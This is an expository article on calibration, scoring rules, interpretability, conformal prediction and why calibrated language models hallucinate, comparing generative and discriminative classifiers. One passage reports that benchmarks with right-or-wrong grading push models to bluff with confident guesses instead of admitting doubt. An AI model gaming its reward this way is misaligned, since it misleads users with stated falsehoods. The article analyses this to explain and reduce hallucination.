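# Reliability, calibration and interpretability of predictive and generative machine learning models

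## What predictive, generative, calibrated and interpretable mean

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to data. A predictive model outputs a label, a number or a probability about a defined target, such as whether a bank transaction is fraudulent, how many units a shop will sell next week, or how likely a patient is to return to hospital within a month. A generative model outputs samples of content, such as an essay, a picture, the structure of a protein or a map of next Tuesday's weather. Many organisations use both kinds, and people choosing between them want to know how far they can rely on the output and whether anyone can find out why the model produced it.

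Predictive models are often described as more reliable and easier to explain than generative ones. IBM's *What is predictive AI?* credits them with "reliable, accurate forecasts". A companion article by Caballar (2024), *Generative AI vs. predictive AI*, says that most generative models "lack explainability", while predictive estimates are "more explainable because they're grounded on numbers and statistics". Scholars make similar claims. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) gives generative models two points out of five for interpretability because they mainly replicate complicated data distributions and do not provide an explicit decision process. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that rich output introduces a new kind of error, the hallucination, which is plausible output that describes something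 false or nonexistent. In one of his examples, an image generator for medical scans added a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone.

Caballar's reason is weak as it stands, because large language models also consist of numbers and statistics. She also compares predictive decision trees and regression with large generative neural networks, which confuses the kind of output with the size of the model. An article in Machine Learning Times points out that predictive methods more sophisticated than decision trees and logistic regression were notorious for producing black boxes well before large language models appeared. A fair test of the claim has to vary one property at a time, which requires stricter definitions of the terms than business writing uses.

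### Two senses of "generative"

In everyday use, "generative" describes a model's output. Rathkopf defines a generative AI model as a system trained to produce complex data structures that follow the patterns of its training data without merely copying the examples. By "complex" he means that the output has many components, like an image or a molecule, whereas a classifier outputs a single value or label.

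Statisticians use "generative" in an older sense, which depends on the probability a model represents. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, by Ng and Jordan, defines a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability p(x, y), which is how often each input x and label y occur together. It then uses Bayes' rule to obtain p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly, or maps inputs to labels without modeling a probability. Since p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y), learning the joint probability means learning how inputs are distributed within each class and how common each class is.

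Suppose 40% of messages are spam, and the word "invoice" appears in 20% of spam and 5% of other mail. A generative spam filter stores those three numbers. For a message containing the word, the filter computes 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 for spam and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for other mail, then divides 0.08 by the sum, 0.11, to get a 73% probability of spam. A discriminative filter estimates the 73% directly from labelled messages, without storing how common the word is. Naive Bayes extends the generative calculation to many words by treating them as independent within each class. Logistic regression, a discriminative method, adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

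Naive Bayes is therefore generative in the statistical sense and predictive in the everyday one. The same language model can be used to classify text with either p(y|x) or p(x|y). Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next piece of text, to judge film reviews in both ways. Their "direct" method places the review first and compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as continuations, which is p(y|x). Their "channel" method places each verdict first and compares the probabilities of the review as a continuation, which is p(x|y). Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained text classifiers from scratch and made a similar change by moving the label from the front of the text to the end. The model has to process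 the text once for every candidate label when the label comes first, but only once in total when it comes last.

GenCast, a weather model built at Google DeepMind (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), is both predictive and generative. It models the probability of different states of the global atmosphere twelve hours ahead, given the current state and the one before it. A discriminative classifier also models a conditional probability, but GenCast outputs a whole weather field. It draws this field at random with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step, as many image generators do. Repeated runs produce different possible futures, and the share in which a cyclone reaches a given coast is a prediction of how likely that is.

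| Model | Probability modelled | Output in use | Statistical sense | Everyday sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Inputs within each class, plus class frequencies | Label or probability | Generative | Predictive |
| Logistic regression | Label given input | Label or probability | Discriminative | Predictive |
| GPT-2, direct method | Verdict given review | One of a fixed set of labels | Discriminative | Predictive here; generative when it writes text |
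| GPT-2, channel method | Review given verdict | One of a fixed set of labels | Generative | Predictive here; generative when it writes text |
| GenCast | Next weather state given the last two | Sampled weather fields | Conditional, like a discriminative model | Generative, and used to forecast |

Some researchers doubt that the statistical distinction is fundamental. Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2020), in *Using the Naive Bayes as a Discriminative Classifier*, proved that naive Bayes can compute the label directly, without a model of the inputs. With T input features, p(y|x) is proportional to p(y)^(1−T) multiplied by the product of p(y|feature) over all the features. They conclude that "generative" and "discriminative" describe how someone uses a model rather than the model itself. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty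 Quantification*, call the distinction "superficial" because Bayes' rule converts either probability into the other.

That is true of exact probabilities, and Patrone and Kearsley mostly consider the limit of infinite data. But developers have finite data and imperfect assumptions. If they fit one family of models to p(x, y) and then to p(y|x), they generally get two different classifiers, which is why Ng and Jordan could compare them. It is therefore useful to know which distribution a model was trained to fit, even where readers can infer little else from the label "generative".

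The everyday sense also depends on use. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SleepFM, a model that learned from unlabelled recordings of sleeping patients. Developers then adapted it to predict disease risk. MIT Sloan's *Machine learning and generative AI* describes how a company that once had to build a classifier to find product defects in customer reviews can now ask a chatbot instead.

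### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies across groups of forecasts. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example that it should rain on roughly 70% of the days to which a model assigns a 70% chance of rain. Suppose that a model issues 100 forecasts of 70% and 60 of the events come true. The forecasts exceed the observed frequency by ten percentage points, so the model is overconfident at that level. Chance could explain the gap, but if every event really had a 70% chance, 60 or fewer would come true only about 2% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because with only ten forecasts of 70%, six or fewer events would come true about 35% of the time even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

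Calibration is also a weak requirement. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A announces a 30% chance every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because nobody could use them to decide which days to carry an umbrella. Forecaster B announces 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are rainy. B is also perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, an ability statisticians call discrimination. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) treats discrimination and calibration as separate domains, because a model can be good at either one and poor at the other.

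*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) examines agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. On GAIA, a benchmark that includes open-ended work on the web, newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but they are no better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

### Scores for probabilities and intervals

Machine learning researchers usually summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, finds the share of correct predictions and the mean confidence in each bin k, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions nₖ in it:

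ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The 100 forecasts of 70% all fall into one bin and give an ECE of 0.10. The weighting makes a nearly empty bin count less than a full one. When a single large error is dangerous, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum calibration error. This is the gap in the worst bin, which an average can hide.

ECE has well-known defects. Its value depends on the bins. In Pavlovic's example, nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads have an ECE of about 0.104 with five bins and 0.176 with ten. *V-ECE* (2026) adds that the binned estimate is biased and tends to be too high. With more than two classes, the usual version uses only the class with the highest probability. A model can also get an ECE of zero with Forecaster A's strategy, for example by outputting "cat, 70%" for every picture when seven of ten pictures show cats.

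The Brier score and log loss instead compare each probability with what happened. Let pᵢ be the forecast probability of event i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. They differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A single forecast can add at most 1 to the sum in the Brier score, but its log loss grows without limit as the forecast probability of the actual outcome approaches zero.

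Both are proper scoring rules. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if the correct probabilities give the best expected value, and strictly proper if no other probabilities do equally well. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the squared term vanishes only when p = q, so reporting q is the only way to minimize the expected score. The same holds for log loss, whose expected value is also lowest at p = q. The average absolute error |p − y|, however, is improper. With q = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, so a forecaster does best by announcing 100% instead of 70%.

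The algebra also shows that the Brier score combines miscalibration with other sources of error. For the 100 forecasts of 70% with 60 successes, it is 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25, and only the 0.01 comes from miscalibration. Forecasters A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.21 and 0.15. If B had announced 80% instead of 60% on those 40 days, B would have been clearly overconfident but would still have beaten A, with a score of 0.166. Because a miscalibrated model can have a good Brier score, *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model* (2026) recommends assessing calibration and discrimination separately.

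The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random case with the event than to a random case without it, with ties counting half. Forecaster A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and B's is 0.79; a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a high value is no evidence that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new figures would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

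Many models predict a quantity, such as a temperature, with an interval around it. The counterpart of calibration is then coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. If a model issues 90% intervals for the temperature on 200 days and the measured temperature falls inside on 150 of them, coverage is 75% and the intervals are too narrow. As with calibration, good coverage can be misleading. A 90% interval that simply contains 90% of a town's recorded temperatures will have about the right coverage over the years but be little help on any given day, so width matters too. Coverage can also be good on average but poor in the cases people care about most, such as heatwaves.

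### When the data change

All these scores measure a model's performance on a particular set of data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A hospital may serve older patients than the one that supplied the training records, or a laboratory may replace its equipment. Medical researchers check for the effects of such shifts with external validation, a test on people from another place, period or setting. ADNEX was developed on data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.91.

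Distribution shift can ruin calibration even when no individual case looks unusual. Patrone and Kearsley stress that the prevalence p(y) is a property of the population and can change while p(x|y), the way each class looks, stays the same. Suppose a test result is four times as common among sick people as among healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, someone with that result has an 80% chance of being sick. In a screening programme where 10% are sick, the chance is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. A model trained on the clinic's patients that still outputs 80% is badly miscalibrated in the screening programme, although its AUROC is unchanged.

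An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training data. If a classifier trained on cats, dogs and toads receives a photograph of a bus, its three probabilities must still add up to one, so it will divide its confidence among three wrong answers and can give one of them 99%. Calibration measured on pictures of animals does not apply to this case. Rathkopf makes the more general point that past success does not guarantee performance in new settings, and that trust based only on past success may collapse once a model is used outside its training distribution.

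### Three kinds of interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can correctly determine why a model gave an output. The definition includes correctness because an explanation can be clear and persuasive but still false.

Some models can be understood by reading them directly. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible generative AI, lists linear models with few inputs, rule lists and decision trees. A reader can follow a decision tree from one question to the next until it reaches an answer, and these steps are the model's actual computation. Logistic regression is almost as easy to read. A weight of 0.69 on the input "smoker" means that smoking doubles the odds of the event if all other inputs stay the same. This works only when the inputs are few and have a known meaning, so a logistic regression on 10,000 unnamed measurements is hardly readable.

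When a model is too large to read, developers often add an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. It may be a heat map of the pixels that influenced a diagnosis, a score for each input's contribution to one prediction, a set of similar training examples, or a small readable model that imitates the large one. The explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. Portincasa and colleagues warn that even the feature-importance scores that accompany many tree-based models are not causal explanations, and that correlated inputs can make them unstable. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, objects that post hoc methods explain an output only once it exists, which is too late when the output is an irreversible action. Yang proposes models whose computation passes through checkpoints that a person can understand and alter before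 the output is final.

Other researchers study a network's internals, an approach often called mechanistic interpretability. They record the activity inside a neural network, form a hypothesis about what some component computes, then change that component and check whether the output changes as predicted. Unlike a heat map, a successful experiment of this kind is evidence about the mechanism itself. Such work is difficult because, as Rathkopf notes, it is unclear whether individual parameters in a deep neural network represent anything at all, whereas the parameters in a traditional scientific model have a known relation to the thing modelled. This difficulty applies equally to deep networks that output the probability of a tumour and those that write essays.

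## Theory: which training losses produce calibrated probabilities

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. Most classifiers train on log loss (also called cross-entropy), and so do base language models, which learn only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that output the true probabilities would minimize it. No real model reaches that minimum, so this property alone doesn't explain why an imperfect model should be calibrated. The best current explanation relies on a much weaker condition than reaching the minimum.

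### No easy gains

Imagine a model that answers many questions with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its average log loss on those questions is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model had said 60% each time instead, the average would have been

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

The loss falls by about 0.023 per question, even though the model still cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Lowering the confidence further, to 50%, would raise the loss again, to 0.693.

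A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment based only on its output would lower its expected loss on new data. Such an adjustment can turn every 70% into 60% but cannot treat two 70% forecasts differently. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. If events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, the definition of a proper loss implies that no other number would score better on them. If they happen at some other rate, replacing 70% with that rate lowers the loss. A calibrated model can still have a high loss. For example, Forecaster A announced a 30% chance of rain every day, and no adjustment based only on those forecasts would have lowered the expected loss.

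Real models are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. For squared error, they define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in loss available from adjustments that change gradually with the forecast. They measure miscalibration without bins, using the smooth calibration error. This is the largest possible average of (y − f) × η(f), where f is the forecast, y is the outcome (0 or 1), and η is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than f does. The two quantities limit each other:

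(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

If every forecast is 70% and 60% of the events happen, the smooth calibration error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss when the adjustments are made to the log odds instead of the probability.

### What the theorems leave open

The equivalence relates two properties of a finished model, but training may not produce either one. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, says logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input x. Half the cases have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The labels are equally likely when x is between −1 and 1, and x determines the label outside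 that range.

Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these data. The best such curve assigns about 80% to points just inside the overlap, where the label is 1 only half the time, and 85% to points a little beyond it, where the label is always 1. Adjusting these forecasts would lower the loss, but the adjusted curve would no longer be a logistic regression on x, so training cannot produce it. A decision tree does not have this problem, since changing the numbers at its leaves can produce any such adjustment.

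Neural networks can approximate such adjustments with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues proved a bound for families of models that contain every adjusted version of their members. If training finds the model that minimizes squared error plus λ times a complexity penalty, and an adjustment raises the penalty by at most 1, then the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a related result for multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the post-processing gap to bound the calibration error of models trained with a penalty on large parameters.

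In practice, developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps and may never find the best model in the family. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that, by the end of training, no simple adjustment to the network's predictions would still lower the loss much. They call the conjecture "informal and speculative".

Loss on the training data can also differ from loss on new data. A network that fits every training example can keep lowering its training loss by moving its confidence towards 100%, even if it gets only 90% of new cases right. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost exactly, was poorly calibrated. They argue that the two losses are nearly the same when the dataset is massive.

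### From labels to sentences

A classifier outputs its confidence directly, but a language model spreads probability over strings of text, and different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples many answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

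They proved that a language model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of that confidence would lower its log loss. If a model is again 70% confident but right 60% of the time, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3. The loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, and falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. On average it falls by 0.023 per question, the same as for the classifier. The theorem covers any way of grouping the answers, including the fixed options of a multiple-choice test, so the equivalence gives no advantage to predictive models over generative ones.

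The rest of the explanation is conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that base models have already made any adjustment that they could easily learn. They also argue that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed. The model needs this prediction because it generates one token at a time and has to start shifting probability with the first token. They proved only the weaker claim that, given such predictions at every point in the answer, a small addition to the model could compute the adjusted probabilities, though training might still fail to find that addition.

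The conjecture implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately, but may not be when they reason at length first, because the final answer is then hard to predict from the question. Nakkiran and colleagues largely found this in their experiments. A model also has to be calibrated on the questions of interest. It could have no easy way left to reduce its loss on its training text as a whole, but still be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history.

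### Why a calibrated text generator writes falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model can produce many false statements even if all its training data are true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published, which a model can learn only from data that state it. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow a rule that a model can learn and apply to numbers it has never seen.

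Kalai and Vempala also use "calibrated" in a special sense. They compare the probability that a model generates a statement with how often the statement occurs in the kind of text the model learned from, not with how often such statements are true.

If a million training documents each report one lunch, and 200,000 of these lunches appear only once, then a document removed at random has a 20% chance of reporting a lunch found nowhere else in the collection. By the same reasoning, called the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of new documents will report lunches missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to unseen lunches. But it cannot distinguish the unseen lunches that happened from the far more numerous ones that didn't, so almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

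Kalai and Vempala proved that, for at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. In the lunch example, 7/√n is 0.007 and the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations is tiny, so a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 19% of the lunches it reported.

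The bound gives no reason to expect false statements about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala argue that published articles are usually in this group, since authors and indexes list them repeatedly. They suggest that invented references may have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store so many titles.

The same probabilities can be useful in one application and misleading in another. Kalai and Vempala point out that a phone keyboard can helpfully suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but if a model made up a complete sentence about a named person's lunch, the sentence would usually be false. Similarly, a model with no information about someone's birthday can do no better than assign each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is a calibrated forecast. If the model instead picks one date at random and states it as a fact, it will be wrong 364 times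 out of 365. The training loss is the same in both cases, and only the form of the output differs.

### Generating text is at least as hard as judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this result to prompts, to answers of "I don't know" and to other kinds of error. They compare generation with a yes/no question: is this text a valid output? Their imaginary test for it consists half of valid texts, drawn as the training data were, and half of errors chosen uniformly at random. A language model can take the test if the examiner counts a text as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid texts, then

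generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training text that falls above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid texts. Every error the model accepts has a probability above 1/E, so a model that accepts a fraction a of the errors must generate errors at least that often. If it rejects a fraction r of the valid texts, then about the same fraction of its own output, to within δ, lies below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most V/E of all output, and the rest of the output below it is errors. Adding the two parts gives a generation error rate of at least a + r − V/E − δ. Since valid texts and errors each make up half the test, a + r is twice the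 test error rate.

We expect a small δ because pretraining should bring the log loss close to a local minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of this loss as one scales the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made that change.

Anything that makes the yes/no question hard therefore also causes errors in generation. One cause is a lack of data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact theorem subtracts δ and two other corrections from this bound, which matter when data are limited. With 100 million training examples the bound is about 18% minus δ, but with one million it is below 8%.

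Another cause is an unsuitable model. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time on average across the two sentences, however much data it has.

### Abstaining, and other objections

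Neither theorem makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never states a falsehood because it answers only from a fixed database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to every other question. This is consistent with the bound because the system says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, which makes δ large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. A model that abstains matches ordinary text less closely, but its probabilities about what is true can still be calibrated.

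Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model cannot avoid hallucinating just by being miscalibrated. Hallucination depends instead on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, and more training data alone cannot prevent this. Saying "I don't know" avoids hallucination because it takes the place of a new claim.

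Das and Srivastava also acknowledge how much the framework simplifies. It treats a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training data, so a true statement that never appears in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it leaves out models that correctly infer something new from what they have learned. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model might hallucinate less about what people ate for lunch if their lunches are predictable.

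The formula is a poor tool for predicting the error rate of a particular chatbot. Miao and Kearns (2025) explored the bound empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that the weights on its terms varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they treat it as a qualitative relationship. They add that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which often can't be observed in real applications.

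*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds to a different argument, from computability theory, that every model must fail on some inputs. It proves that even if this is true, enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination negligible. This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's result, which applies when the data are insufficient. But Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows, so more text may add new rare facts as well as repeat old ones.

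### Rewarding only right answers

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant by training it on instructions, preferences or rewards, sometimes uses losses or rewards that are not proper scoring rules. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, and answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.60 if it always gives A. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model's probability of A towards 100%, whereas log loss is lowest when that probability is 60%.

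This reward also gives a model no reason to admit doubt, because "I don't know" earns nothing and even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right does better on average. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used such right-or-wrong grading, with no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimize for these benchmarks encourage their models to bluff.

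Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points.

The penalty encourages a model to abstain at the right times but not to state a probability. Developers who want calibrated probabilities could ask the model for one with each answer and reward it according to that probability's Brier score, so training on rewards need not ruin calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, but does not rule it out.

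### Squared error gives a mean without a margin

Many predictive models output a quantity, such as a price or an amount of rain, and train on squared error. If the outcome Y has mean m for a given input and the model outputs c, the expected loss is

E[(Y − c)²] = (m − c)² + Var(Y)

Under squared error, the model's best output is the conditional mean, m, because it cannot change the variance, Var(Y). For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability of "yes", and squared error is the Brier score. For other quantities, the mean contains no information about how far the outcome may be from it.

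Suppose one town is certain to get 20 mm of rain tomorrow, while another is equally likely to get nothing or 40 mm. A model that minimizes squared error will predict 20 mm for both. The second town cannot get that amount, and the prediction does not show how uncertain its rainfall is. Predictive models therefore do not automatically have known error margins. One remedy is to have the model output a probability distribution and train it on a proper score for distributions, such as the continuous ranked probability score.

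### Adding intervals with conformal prediction

Developers can also add margins to a finished model. Conformal prediction does so using held-out cases, which played no part in training. Take a model that predicts house prices, 99 held-out sales and a target coverage of 90%:

1. Predict the price of each of the 99 houses.
2. Give each house a score equal to the absolute difference between its predicted price and its actual price.
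3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is $40,000.
4. For a new house, report the predicted price plus or minus $40,000.

The developer chooses the 90th score because the new house brings the total to 100. If the new house is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the actual price whenever that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability of coverage is 90%. Ties can only raise it. In general, with n held-out cases, the developer multiplies n + 1 by the target coverage and rounds up to find which score to use.

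The calculation does not require a good model or a correct theory of house prices. A bad model produces large scores and wide intervals, but coverage is still 90%. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the model gave the correct label, and the output is the set of all labels whose scores fall within the limit. The same approach works for a generative model that chooses among a few possible answers, but it is much harder to apply to essays because no one can list every acceptable one.

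Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 100 cases are equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from one population satisfy it. If house prices crashed after the held-out sales, the new house is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and coverage can be far below 90%.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. A particular set of 99 may contain houses that are unusually easy to predict, which makes the intervals too narrow. With 99 random cases, the actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

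Finally, the guarantee is an average over all new cases, so coverage in a subgroup can fall below the guaranteed level. Suppose 90% of sales are in cities, where the intervals contain the price 95% of the time, and 10% are in the countryside, where they contain it only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but the intervals miss most rural prices. A developer who knows which groups matter can repeat the procedure within each one, but every group then needs its own held-out cases. For 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine cases, and with only nine, the margin has to be the largest error among them.

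## Experiments: two kinds of classifier when the data change

Conformal guarantees and calibration can both fail when the data change, but how much a model is affected may depend on what it learned. Generative and discriminative classifiers are useful to compare because both output a label, but generative classifiers learn p(x|y) and discriminative ones learn p(y|x).

### Learning faster or ending up better

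In 2001, Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. Both classifiers add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, so they differ only in how they choose the weights. As the training data grow, the error of each classifier approaches a limit. Ng and Jordan analysed a version of logistic regression that picks the weights with the fewest errors, and proved that its limit is no higher than that of naive Bayes. With enough data, this version finds the best linear classifier, and naive Bayes cannot do better because it is also linear.

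But naive Bayes can get close to its limit much sooner. With n features, it may need a number of examples on the order of log n, whereas logistic regression needs a number proportional to n. The reason is that naive Bayes only estimates separate frequencies, such as the share of spam that contains "invoice". Adding other words to the filter does not make this frequency harder to estimate, though it creates more chances that some frequency will be badly wrong. Two classes and n yes/no features give 2n frequencies. By a standard bound, after m examples of a class, each of its frequencies has a probability of at most 2e^(−2ε²m) of being wrong by more than ε. To keep all the errors below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

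m = ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

examples of each class. For errors below five percentage points with 95% probability, this is about 1,800 examples per class with 100 features and about 2,700 with 10,000. A hundred times as many features requires only half as many examples again.

Naive Bayes can assign wrong labels even when its estimated frequencies are accurate, because it adds up n terms and each has its own error. Ng and Jordan therefore also require that the total usually lies far from the threshold. This holds if a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class and the features do not depend too strongly on one another within a class. The fast rate is not assured if, for example, only three features in a thousand carry such information.

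Experiments on 15 datasets largely agreed with the theory, though logistic regression did not catch up in a few cases, mostly on small datasets. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets and got error curves of the same general shape.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory to more than two classes. They also replaced the unrealistic assumption that logistic regression minimizes the number of errors directly with an analysis of the log loss that developers actually use. The two rates stayed the same. They then trained both classifiers on features extracted from small photographs by pretrained vision networks. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every setting. However, the pattern in which naive Bayes leads at first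 and logistic regression then overtakes it appeared only when the network had been pretrained on labelled images.

Which kind of classifier does better also depends on the size of the model. In 2025, Kasa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, from scratch on nine text datasets. With 12 layers, the generative classifiers did better than the discriminative one when labelled examples were scarce. With one layer, every method performed close to chance on scarce data, and only the discriminative classifier kept improving as the data grew.

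### Counting the same evidence twice

These results concern label errors, but naive Bayes can predict the right label and still give a badly wrong probability. In the spam example, the word "invoice" appears in 20% of spam and 5% of other mail, a likelihood ratio of 4. If half of all mail is spam, finding the word raises the odds that a message is spam from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

Now suppose "attached" appears in exactly the same messages as "invoice". The second word adds no information, so 80% of the messages with both words are still spam. But naive Bayes treats the words as independent within each class and multiplies the odds by 4 again, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of spam. A third word that always appears with the other two would raise the probability to 98%.

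This error may not lower accuracy. If every piece of evidence has one such duplicate and the classes are equally common, naive Bayes squares the odds of every message. Squaring leaves the messages in the same order and keeps each one's probability on the same side of 50%, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same while calibration gets much worse.

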